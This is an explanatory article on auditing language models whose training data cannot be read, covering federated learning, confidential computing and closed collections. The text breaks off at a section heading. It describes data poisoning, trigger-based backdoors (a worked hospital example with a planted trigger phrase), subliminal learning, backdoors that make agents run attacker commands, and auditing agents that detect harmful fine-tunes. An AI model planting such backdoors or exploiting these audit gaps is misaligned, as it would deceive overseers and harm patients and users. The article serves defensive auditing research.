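# Auditing a model's values when its developers cannot inspect the training data

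## Three ways training data becomes unreadable, and what an auditor can still see

A language model's values are its stable dispositions about what to favour, what to refuse and whose interests to serve. Auditors investigate whether the model has dispositions that its developers did not want, including any that do not appear in ordinary use or in its answers to direct questions. They can question the model, study its internal activity, or examine its training data. The data is often the quickest place to look, because a person can sometimes recognise the cause of a bad disposition on sight.

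Some developers cannot read the data they train on. Hospitals, banks and phone users hold text that would make models more useful, but privacy law, contracts or caution stop them from handing it over. Engineers have found three ways to train on such data anyway. In federated learning, the data stays on its holders' machines, and only the results of local training are sent out. In confidential computing, the holders encrypt the data so that only sealed hardware can decrypt it. The third way is a licence that lets software process a text collection but forbids people to read it.

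When developers cannot inspect a model's training data, a person who contributes data or breaks into a contributor's systems may be able to change the model's values without anyone seeing how. How much harder this tampering is to detect than in ordinary training, if at all, depends on what evidence remains.

### How data shapes values, and how developers check it

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the text in the training data. The basic step is gradient descent. A training program takes a small batch of examples $b$, measures with a loss function $\ell$ how badly the model predicts them, and computes the gradient, which points in the direction that would increase the loss fastest. It then moves every parameter a little the other way:

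$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

where $w$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

A model picks up values from its training examples, without anyone writing them into the training procedure. Training on a thousand dialogues in which an assistant declines to forge a prescription makes the model more likely to decline such requests, and often more likely to decline in situations that none of the dialogues described. The same process can produce dispositions that nobody wanted. For example, an assistant trained on sales transcripts may start recommending the more expensive product. Developers do much of their deliberate shaping through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset, where even a few thousand examples can make a visible difference.

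Developers who can read their data usually start by reading a random sample. This takes little effort but easily misses rare problems. If a share $p$ of the examples is bad, a sample of $n$ contains at least one bad example with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. With 250 bad examples in a million, someone who reads 1,000 has about a 22 percent chance of seeing at least one, and would have to read about 12,000 for a 95 percent chance. The reader must also recognise the example as bad.

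A filter is a program, often a small trained classifier, that goes through every document in the dataset and sorts or discards it. To prepare a language model's training corpus, *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to extract news articles and creative writing from general web text, and filtered code and Reddit posts for quality. Someone has to decide what such a filter should look for, normally by reading examples and checking what the filter discarded.

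Tracing starts with a behaviour and works back to its source. When a model gives a strange answer, the developers search the training set for the answer's wording, or estimate mathematically which examples contributed most to it. They read the suspected examples, remove them, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour goes away.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means placing examples in training data to change a model's behaviour. Suppose several hospitals jointly fine-tune an assistant that drafts treatment plans. An employee of one hospital, paid by a drug maker, adds a few hundred invented patient notes in which the plan always names that maker's painkiller. The finished model may then favour the painkiller for all patients. A doctor who tried the model for an afternoon would probably notice.

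A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. The employee could mention the painkiller only in invented notes that contain the phrase "seen at the morning clinic", and add ordinary notes with neither. The model would then behave well in any test that left out the phrase. If the data is readable, the scheme is fairly easy to detect, because a search for the drug's name would return several hundred notes from a single hospital, all with the same odd phrase.

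To measure how well an audit method finds such things, researchers deliberately give a test model a hidden behaviour, then try the method on that model and on harmless ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless models that the method wrongly flags. AUROC measures how well a check separates bad cases from good ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

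### Federated learning

Google researchers proposed federated learning in 2016 for phones, whose photos and typed messages seemed too private to collect. Each data holder, or client, trains a copy of the model locally. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard algorithm, federated averaging. One round goes as follows.

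1. A central server holds the current parameters $w_t$ and picks a random fraction of the clients.
2. The server sends $w_t$ to each of them.
3. Client $k$ runs gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples, usually passing over them several times, and arrives at its own version of the parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$.
4. The clients return their versions, and the server averages them, giving more weight to clients with more examples:

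$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples across the clients in that round. A client's update is the change its local training makes to the model, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. Because the fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one, the formula is equivalent to adding the weighted average of the updates to the old model.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 100, 300 and 600 patient notes, and local training raises one parameter of their shared model by 0.12 at A, 0.10 at B and 0.01 at C. Weighted by each hospital's share of the notes, the shared parameter rises by $0.1 \times 0.12 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.6 \times 0.01 = 0.048$. Hospital A holds a tenth of the notes but accounts for a quarter of the increase because its update is large. That could be a sign of poisoning, or A could be a children's hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's. McMahan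 and colleagues treat such differences between clients as a defining feature of federated data, so an unusual update is weak evidence of anything by itself.

Averaging also blends every contribution into the same weights. No part of the final model comes from hospital A alone, and nobody can remove A's influence afterwards. With plain averaging, the server still receives each update separately and can screen it. A later auditor may find no stored updates to examine. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to keep updates once the server had applied them, and considered their short life a privacy advantage.

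A client's update can reveal a good deal about its data, including, in common designs for text, which words the client typed. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update. The protocol relies on the server needing only two totals, the number of examples and the sum of the updates after each is multiplied by its client's example count.

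For the three hospitals, those products are $100 \times 0.12 = 12$, $300 \times 0.10 = 30$ and $600 \times 0.01 = 6$. Before sending anything, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Say A and B agree on 41, A and C on 88, and B and C on 23. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so 99 + 1 gives 0.

| Hospital | Value to protect | Masks | What the server receives |
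|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +41, +88 | 41 |
| B | 30 | −41, +23 | 12 |
| C | 6 | −88, −23 | 95 |
| Sum | 48 | 0 | 148, or 48 modulo 100 |

Each mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masks cancel out in the total. The server divides 48 by the 1,000 notes and gets the right answer, 0.048. It can learn nothing from the individual numbers it received, which look random. Values of 40, 4 and 4 would have produced the same total, and neither the server nor an auditor could tell the difference.

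Real systems do this for every parameter at once, after converting the updates to whole numbers, and they must handle phones that go offline partway through. If hospital A masked its value and then disappeared, the masks it shared with B and C would stay in the sum and make it useless. *LightSecAgg* (2021) works through this case with three users. To solve this problem, each client in the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues splits its secrets into shares and distributes them among the others, so that a large enough group of remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks. Each client also adds a private mask to its value, which protects the value if the client was late rather than offline. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients.

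When a server cannot see individual updates, an auditor cannot rely on it to catch harmful ones. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can then submit any parameters.

Some hospitals now use federated learning. *Federated Learning*, from the US National Cancer Institute, explains that the institute is funding four centres in 2026 to adapt MedGemma, Google's openly available medical model, to better match cancer patients with clinical trials. Patient data stays at each centre, and the centres combine LoRA adapters. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, adapters of width 16 need only 131,072. This arrangement could help an auditor, because the adapter is the entire difference between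 the original model and the fine-tuned one.

Another group of four US cancer centres, the Cancer AI Alliance, is testing a platform with eight pilot projects. Fred Hutch (2026), one of the members, describes a model that predicts which patients with cancer in the bones need early radiation. Such a model has errors rather than values in any rich sense, but poisoning would work on it in much the same way. Each centre trains on about 70 percent of its records, sends back weights and performance measures, and later tests the combined model on the other 30 percent. This test is a sensible guard against honest mistakes but little help against a dishonest centre, which could poison both sets of records so that the model scores well on both.

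### Confidential computing

Confidential computing moves the data to the developer's side but keeps it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that protects code and data even from the machine's operator. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) distinguish two guarantees of such hardware, confidentiality, which means that outsiders cannot see what is inside, and integrity, which means that nobody has tampered with the computation. TEEs were long a feature of ordinary processors, but large models train on graphics chips. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations all support confidential computing, which protects training and fine-tuning data during processing.

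Attestation lets data holders check what a TEE will do with the text they send it. When the TEE starts up, the hardware computes a hash of the code it has loaded, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the code changes. The hardware signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hash with that of a program they have read. The result is a signed statement of which code ran and, if the designers provided for it, on which data.

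Google now trains models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, in this way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how encrypted loading and attestation fit together. A key service, itself running in TEEs, creates pairs of keys, one to encrypt data and one to decrypt it. The phone fetches the encryption key and checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and an access policy naming the programs allowed to process the data. It then encrypts the user's text, ties it cryptographically to that policy and uploads it. Later, a TEE running a training program requests the decryption key, which the key service releases only if the attested code matches the policy. Decryption and training happen inside the TEE, and the operator sees only what the program releases, such as finished versions of the model.

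Google still calls this federated learning. In 2024 its researchers redefined the term around the clients' control over their data, and most of the computation now takes place on Google's servers. An auditor should therefore ask where the data is and who holds the keys, since neither is clear from the method's name.

The program also has to make sure that the released model does not expose any one user, and it does so with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one contributor's data can change the trained model. In its common form the definition reads

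$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one contributor's data, where $M$ is the training procedure and $S$ any set of models it might produce. Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that the contributor hardly matters. Training programs usually achieve this by capping the size of each contribution and adding random noise. The limit applies to poisoners too, which makes it a modest defence. It loosens as more contributors act together.

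An auditor can see more of the training program than in Google's earlier keyboard system, but less of the updates. In that system, phones computed the updates, the server received masked sums, and outsiders could not verify what the server did next. Now the training program is public, including fingerprints of the software that runs it. Material that the operator loads at run time, such as settings or a proprietary step for processing each user's data, stays private, though an auditor can read how the program uses it. The updates are now computed inside a sealed environment, and nobody sees even their sum unless the program releases them. An auditor can still compare two successive released versions of the model to see roughly what changed between them.

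None of this improves the data. The kind of certificate Allen and colleagues describe links an output to a program and an input, but the invented notes from hospital A would pass through an attested program like any others. Daly and colleagues also acknowledge that current TEEs have known limitations that weaken their security guarantees.

### Licensed and closed collections

Sometimes a rule limits how much of the data people may read. HathiTrust, a digital library founded by American research libraries, holds scans of millions of books, many still in copyright. Its *Non-Consumptive Use Policy* allows research in which software analyses the volumes, but not research in which someone "reads or displays substantial portions" of an in-copyright volume to understand what it expresses. The wording closely follows the settlement that a US court rejected in the Authors Guild's case against Google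 Books, as Downie recounts in a talk. Downie also lists machine learning and AI among the examples of non-consumptive research.

The library's research center (HTRC) runs a service on these terms. In 2018 it opened the text of the full collection, then 16.7 million items, to computational analysis (HathiTrust, 2018). Researchers work in "data capsules", which are controlled computing environments. Those from member institutions can apply for access to copyrighted items, and HTRC reviews whether the research is legitimate and whether the applicant understands the policy. All of this access is for research and education, so permission to count words in a novel does not imply permission to train a commercial model on it. The word "substantial" matters most to an auditor, because it seems to leave room for reading a few lines around a suspicious match.

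Other owners will not let their collections leave the building at all. FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a model design for that situation. It builds on the mixture of experts, a common architecture in which each layer of the network contains several alternative blocks, the experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token (a word or piece of a word). For a token with internal representation $h$, the router gives every expert $E_i$ a score. The few experts with the highest scores, the set $T$, do the work, and the layer's output is

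$$\sum_{i \in T} p_i\, E_i(h)$$

where $p_i$ is a positive weight that the layer computes from the expert's score with the softmax function, so that a higher score gives an expert more say.

Developers normally train all the experts and the router together on pooled data. In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains a new expert separately. The owner downloads a public model, copies its blocks to create the expert, and freezes the original weights. Training on the closed data changes only the new expert and its row of the router. Because every owner trains against the same frozen model, the developer can later combine the experts by stacking them and their router rows, without further training.

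To build FlexOlmo, Shi and colleagues started with a public model of 7 billion parameters and added seven experts, each trained on 50 billion tokens. The joined model has 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active at a time. It averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. The closed collections were stand-ins that the researchers could read, such as news, code, academic papers and Reddit posts. The experiment therefore demonstrates the method but doesn't test it with secret data or a dishonest data owner.

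The design is useful for audits because each FlexOlmo expert stays separate and has a known owner, whereas federated averaging blends all contributions together. Removing an expert removes its data's influence. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but barely changed on unrelated tasks. If hospital A had supplied an expert, an auditor could run the model with and without it and compare the treatment plans.

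Each owner trains the row of the router that determines how often its own expert is used, so a dishonest owner might try to make its expert active well outside its subject. FlexOlmo subtracts a fixed amount from the scores of the added experts, but its purpose in doing so is to make the joined model work better, and the subtraction should not be treated as a defence.

The method can also produce a set of public documents that an auditor can read. To fine-tune the router after joining, an owner may select the public documents that most resemble the closed ones, using a classifier trained to tell the two apart. This proxy set gives an impression of the closed data, but the owner chooses it, and a few hundred notes planted in the closed data would hardly show up among the public look-alikes.

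### The evidence that remains

An auditor who works for the developer can almost always read the model's final weights and internal activity, which is called white-box access. Outside auditors often get only black-box access, which means they can only query the model.

The developer usually also still has the reference model, a trusted version from before training on the unseen data. This is the original MedGemma in the NCI project and the public model in FlexOlmo. In all three settings, an auditor can compare the model with its reference model to find out what training changed, which is called model diffing. This requires an earlier version, so it can't be done when a developer trains from random starting values on unseen data alone. The reference model also deserves trust only to the extent that someone has examined it.

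| Evidence | Federated learning, plain averaging | Federated learning, secure aggregation | Confidential computing | Closed collection, expert trained by its owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | No, stays with the clients | No, stays with the clients | No, readable only inside the TEE | No, stays with the owner |
| Single updates | Yes, if the server kept them | No | No, unless the approved program releases them | Only the finished expert |
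| Summed updates | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, from successive released versions | None exist, as nobody sums the experts |
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the program releases them | Yes, expert by expert |
| Reference model | Usually | Usually | Usually | Yes, the public model |
| Data holder's own statements | Yes, on trust | Yes, on trust | Yes, on trust, with attestation of the code | Yes, on trust, perhaps with a proxy set |

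Under a licence like HathiTrust's, the developer's staff may not read the training text. If the developer trains the model itself, it can still record every update and every intermediate version of the model, so only the top row of the table is missing.

The bottom row is the weakest evidence. Data holders can describe where their data came from and how they cleaned it, but they may lie or not know that somebody has tampered with the records. They also don't have to report much in current paperwork. NCI is preparing "model cards" for its network, and the published examples of what they cover include a model's purpose, the kind and format of data it needs, privacy protections and performance, but not checks for tampering.

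### Degrees of unreadable

When a developer cannot inspect its training data, this usually means that no person there may read the text. Programs still read it during training, and a program that can train on hospital notes can also count how often they name a certain painkiller. Someone has to decide which programs may run, and *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) surveys how existing platforms handle this. With Apheris, the data holder specifies who may run which computations on which dataset, and within what limits. Fed-BioMed requires each site to approve a training plan before it runs. NVIDIA's FLARE, the software behind the cancer consortium that NCI (2026) calls FLAIMME, applies each site's own rules automatically. On any of these platforms, an auditor could in principle propose a checking program and ask the data holders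 to approve it.

Kassem and colleagues also report that Flower, another federated platform, can log communications down to individual gradients. If these were logged, the updates would still exist months later. Staff of Flower, NVIDIA and Apheris helped write the paper, so these reports come partly from the companies that make the products.

Secure aggregation hides less when few clients take part. Google's researchers envisioned about 10,000 phones per round. With four hospitals, any one of them can subtract its own update from the total to get the sum of the other three, and with only two, each can recover the other's update.

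The finished weights also leak a little of the training data. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from their mathematics collection, gave models the first 32 tokens of each, and counted how many documents each model continued almost exactly in ten attempts. The expert trained on that collection did so for 1.6 percent of the documents, the joined FlexOlmo model for 0.7 percent, and a model that had never seen the collection for 0.1 percent. The test is of limited use to an auditor because it requires the opening text of documents the auditor is not supposed to have.

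Updates can leak far more than that. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (November 2026), Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues showed that one participant can recover other participants' private sentences word for word from combined updates, up to 80.2 percent of them in one series of tests. Results like this will probably lead data holders to add more noise and restrict access further, which would leave auditors with less to examine.

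How much an auditor can do also depends on when the audit begins. Google's keyboard system ties each upload to a list of permitted programs before the data leaves the phone, so an auditor cannot run a check on that data unless the check was already on the list. After a set period, the key service is meant to refuse decryption even to permitted programs.

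## How much detection is lost without the data

An auditor who cannot read the training data can still question the finished model and compare its answers with those of the reference model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) came close to measuring how much weaker such an audit is. They gave the same auditor different sets of tools, some with the training data and some without, and counted how often it caught harmful models.

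### One auditor, nine sets of tools

OpenAI and other companies let customers upload data and fine-tune a model on it. A customer could use this to remove a model's refusals, and more sophisticated attacks get past content filters because each example looks harmless. The company can read the uploads, but Egler and colleagues could withhold the data from their auditor.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It had to investigate a fine-tuned model and finish with a risk score from 0 to 10. The possible tools were:

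- reading single examples from the dataset
- a summary of the whole dataset, for which other models go through every example and pick out suspicious ones
- putting the same question to the fine-tuned model and the reference model
- a safety benchmark of 330 harmful requests, which measures how often a model complies
- a tailored benchmark, in which the agent can change every request, for example by adding a suspected trigger
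- running Python code, mainly to encode and decode text

The eight harmful test models came from attacks in earlier research. Two stop refusing harmful requests under a particular system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation). Two learned a code and answer harmful requests only in that code. Two were trained on insecure computer code, which can make a model behave maliciously in areas well beyond programming, and one of these misbehaves only after a trigger. One was trained on 10 harmful examples mixed with 990 harmless ones, and one on lists of numbers that a misaligned model had written. The five harmless models were trained on two ordinary instruction datasets, protein research, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code with a stated educational purpose.

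With each set of tools, the agent audited all 13 models 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. The false positive rate is the share of those 100 audits that raised a false alarm.

| Tools | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Dataset | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
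| Dataset, questions | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Dataset, questions, benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Dataset, questions, summary | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Dataset, questions, tailored benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Dataset, questions, tailored benchmark, summary | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| Dataset, questions, tailored benchmark, summary, Python | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The agent could ask any question and see the reference model's answer next to the fine-tuned model's, but with questions alone it caught only 1.4 percent of the harmful models at a 1 percent false positive rate. Flagging models at random would have caught 1 percent. The detection rate was 19.4 percent with the benchmark alone, 23.1 percent with the dataset alone, and 56.2 percent with the fullest set of tools.

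### Why the data helps so much

The dataset helps the auditor mainly by showing which inputs to try. In one audit, the agent read three encoded examples from the dataset, worked out the code, and used it to ask the fine-tuned model and a reference model how to make a bomb. The reference model could not understand the question, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer. Without the dataset, an agent would have had to guess the code. If the code is a shuffled alphabet, there are $26! \approx 4 \times 10^{26}$ possibilities.

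The same goes for triggers and system prompts. The agent found the trigger string in the dataset and put it in front of a harmful request, and the model no longer refused. In the hospital example from the previous section, an auditor who had read a few of the invented notes would soon try the phrase "seen at the morning clinic", which nobody would think of otherwise.

This also explains why the benchmark detects so much more when the agent has the training data. Its 330 requests are in plain English and contain no triggers, so several of the harmful models pass it. An agent that has learned the trigger from the data can add it to all 330 requests.

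### Estimating the loss

An auditor of a federated hospital model would have roughly the questions and the benchmark but not the dataset, and the table has no row for that combination. In the nearest comparison, an agent with only the benchmark detected 19.4 percent of harmful models at a 1 percent false positive rate, while an agent with the benchmark, questions and the dataset detected 35.6 percent. At a 5 percent false positive rate, the figures were 29.4 and 58.8 percent. So an auditor without the data would catch about half as many harmful models. The real loss may be somewhat smaller, because the benchmark-only agent couldn't ask its own questions, though adding questions to the dataset lowered detection slightly.

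These numbers are rough. With 100 audits of harmless models, a 1 percent false positive rate allows only one false alarm, so a single odd audit can move the threshold a long way. The 5 percent column is the better guide. Adding Python to the second-largest set of tools raised detection only from 59.5 to 60.1 percent in that column, but from 4.2 to 56.2 percent in the 1 percent column. Egler and colleagues also picked attacks that content filters miss, and with cruder poisons the advantage of having the data would probably be larger. Claude Sonnet 4 is well behind today's models, which would probably do better in every row, but it is unclear whether the gap between the rows would shrink.

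Some of the false alarms came from the same field as the hospital example. The agent gave the protein model high risk scores because it mistook the model's training data for false medical information. Other harmless models had actually become slightly less safe. The Kashmiri model, for example, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were of little use. An auditor of a medical model can expect borderline cases like these, which are harder to tell from an attack without the data.

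In a second experiment, repeating the audit raised detection without any false alarms from 5.6 to 49.4 percent. Ten agents each audited the model with the dataset and questions, and an eleventh read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. A single audit with these tools cost about one dollar, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning, so repeating it is affordable. Nobody has published the same test without the dataset. Repetition may help less there, since ten agents that can't guess a code are not much better than one.

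### How few poisoned documents are enough

Half of the detections may seem a lot to lose, but readable data is not the same as safe data. With 250 poisoned documents in a million, as in the previous section, someone who reads 1,000 at random will probably miss them all. For a poisoned share $p$, the sample size $n$ that gives a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

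That is 12,000 documents in this case. If the same 250 documents were spread among 100 million, the reader would need to sample 1.2 million.

An attacker can plant a backdoor with a few hundred documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest pretraining experiment of its kind at the time. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

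Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. In the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text. If the clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them, and someone would have to read about 1.9 million documents for a 95 percent chance of finding a poisoned one. At a minute per document, that would take about 15 years of full-time work.

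Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor worked about as well after they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Adding clean data therefore makes this kind of poison harder to find by reading samples but does little to weaken it.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and the experiment did not cover the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command, and found that it survived clean later training. With 0.1 percent of the training text poisoned, the most effective version worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1 percent of test prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. In a single run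 with 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005 percent, a weaker version still worked on 1.4 percent of prompts, which is too few for a reliable attack but more than the zero measured without the trigger.

Fine-tuning experiments also suggest a minimum number of poisoned examples. Across 161 runs, *SilentCall* (2026) reports no working backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up about half of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 examples for one model and a few thousand for another. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and how far its training has progressed. So 250 is a low figure for an easy behaviour, and for more complex ones an auditor should expect hundreds to thousands of examples,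 which is still a tiny part of most datasets.

### Poisons that are hard to see in readable data

Auditors who have the training data may still fail to recognise a poisoned document. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poison that survived all 11 data-level defences tested. Its strength depended on its share of the data, not on the number of poisoned examples, so the rule that poisoning takes a constant number of examples has exceptions. Audits of the finished model sometimes caught the poison, but they worked less well when the behaviour needed a trigger.

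A check can also fail because it looks at one dataset at a time. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain name appeared, but it never did. When they mixed the same examples with 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model answered in German 72.0 percent of the time when the name was present and never when it was absent. Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether the German is tied to the name or to the task, and that the clean examples, which have the task but not the name, show that it is tied to the name.

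This is a problem for federated learning. Suppose hospital A trains a trial model on its own notes, finds nothing wrong and declares the notes harmless. Adding clean notes from hospitals B and C could still bring out a backdoor that the trial did not show. In the experiments, the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, as they probably would if several hospitals wrote the same kind of note. But the experiments used two small models and artificial poisons, so we don't yet know how often this would happen with real data.

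### Subliminal learning

The poisoned German examples were lists of numbers and contained no German. They worked through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the cat far more often than before. Clarke and colleagues also removed numbers with cultural associations, such as 13 and 666. A person could read all the remaining lists without learning anything about the teacher's preferences.

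The likely explanation is that the teacher's instructions slightly change which numbers it is more likely to produce. The student starts from the same model as the teacher, so the easiest way for it to imitate those numbers is through an internal change that also produces the trait. In the standard experiment, the effect largely disappears if teacher and student come from different models.

The effect can transmit more than animal preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports experiments that transmitted a backdoor, a new ability and a tendency to hack in an agent's environment, though the results were sensitive to the exact set-up.

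Nief and colleagues consider the phenomenon fragile. In one series, a student that had learned a preference for wolves named the wolf in 50.4 percent of its answers when given the system prompt from its training. Without a system prompt, it did so in 12.9 percent, not far above the 8.9 percent from before fine-tuning. The effect was also weak when the LoRA adapters were very narrow or very wide, and it vanished when all the weights were trained. Clarke and colleagues disagree in part. One of their models did learn the German habit when all the weights were trained, but in most of those runs it lost the habit as training continued.

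Hospitals that combine LoRA adapters for a shared, openly available model, as in the cancer institute's project, meet two of these conditions. A third condition is that the poisoned text must come from a model with the trait, so this risk could arise from notes drafted by an AI system but not from notes typed by doctors.

Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate of the eight attacks in the experiment by Egler and colleagues. When the agent flagged the model, it was often suspicious of the wording of the requests, such as the insistence on "just the numbers", rather than the numbers themselves.

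### Whether other resources can replace the data

An auditor who is refused the training data might ask for substitutes such as access to the model's internal activity, more queries or more computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how far these three can replace one another. The "data" in the title means queries to the model and its answers, not training data.

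The method trains a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out an audit task, and repeats this with many combinations of the three resources. Model access starts with the output alone. The next level adds the raw scores or word probabilities behind the output, and further levels add hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. Computing power here means the size of the probe. If two combinations give equally good audits, an auditor can substitute one for the other.

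In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\text{average prediction for group 1} - \text{average prediction for group 0}\,\right|$$

With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and averages over more outputs are more accurate.

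The second task was to detect cheating by a developer who, when asked about one input, returns the model's answer to another. With access to only the model's output, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, which is chance, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it used. Access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by another 0.05.

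The third task, detecting lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, fell between the other two. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 example conversations but no hidden layer, the probe reached 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 conversations and one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, it reached 0.98. For Mistral's model, however, more conversations could make up for the missing layers.

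These probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most conversations, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and adding conversations often made it worse. An auditor without the training data usually has this problem. An auditor who suspects a planted preference for one drug can build a probe for that preference, but one with no idea what a contributor might have planted has to hope that a general probe will detect it.

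Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to training data, though they name this as a possible extension, so no one has yet measured how much that access improves detection. They cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with the model's weights and training data found a hidden objective and a team limited to queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the comparison doesn't show how much the data alone helped.

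### Which poisons become harder to find

Hiding the data makes the largest difference with poisons that are easy to spot in the data but affect the model's behavior only when it gets an unusual input, such as a secret code, trigger phrase or special system prompt. An auditor who can read the data may be able to reconstruct that input from a few examples. Otherwise, the auditor has to keep testing ordinary inputs until it turns up by chance. If the phrase "seen at the morning clinic" appears in one real note in 100,000, the auditor has to test the model on 300,000 ordinary notes for a 95 percent chance of trying the phrase at least once.

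Poisoned data from a single contributor also becomes much harder to find. If 500 of hospital A's 5,000 notes are invented, someone who is allowed to read the notes needs to check only about 29 to have a 95 percent chance of finding an invented one. In federated learning, nobody outside A can read them, and dishonest clients can exploit this.

A change that shows up in ordinary use is only a little harder to detect without the training data. Suppose the reference model recommends a certain painkiller in 10 percent of treatment plans and the fine-tuned model recommends it in 15 percent. By a standard statistical rule, about 700 plans from each model are enough to detect the difference four times out of five. The training data would mainly help auditors find out where the preference came from.

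Subliminal learning and the poison of Draganov and colleagues were already hard to find in readable data, so an auditor loses little when the data is hidden. The same is true of a few hundred poisoned documents in a web-sized collection if people would only have read samples. The auditor loses more if a program could have searched every document, because it can find a known phrase in a collection of any size. The loss is greatest for fine-tuning on small, specialised datasets, such as many sets of hospital notes, because people could otherwise have read them in full.

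## Checking data that nobody is allowed to read

A search for the painkiller's name would expose hospital A's invented notes without anyone having to read them. A program could search all 5,000 notes inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and release only the number of matches and the phrase they share. Before relying on the result, the auditor needs evidence that this program ran, that it covered all the notes, and that the developer then trained the model on the same notes and nothing else.

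### Tying the data to the finished model

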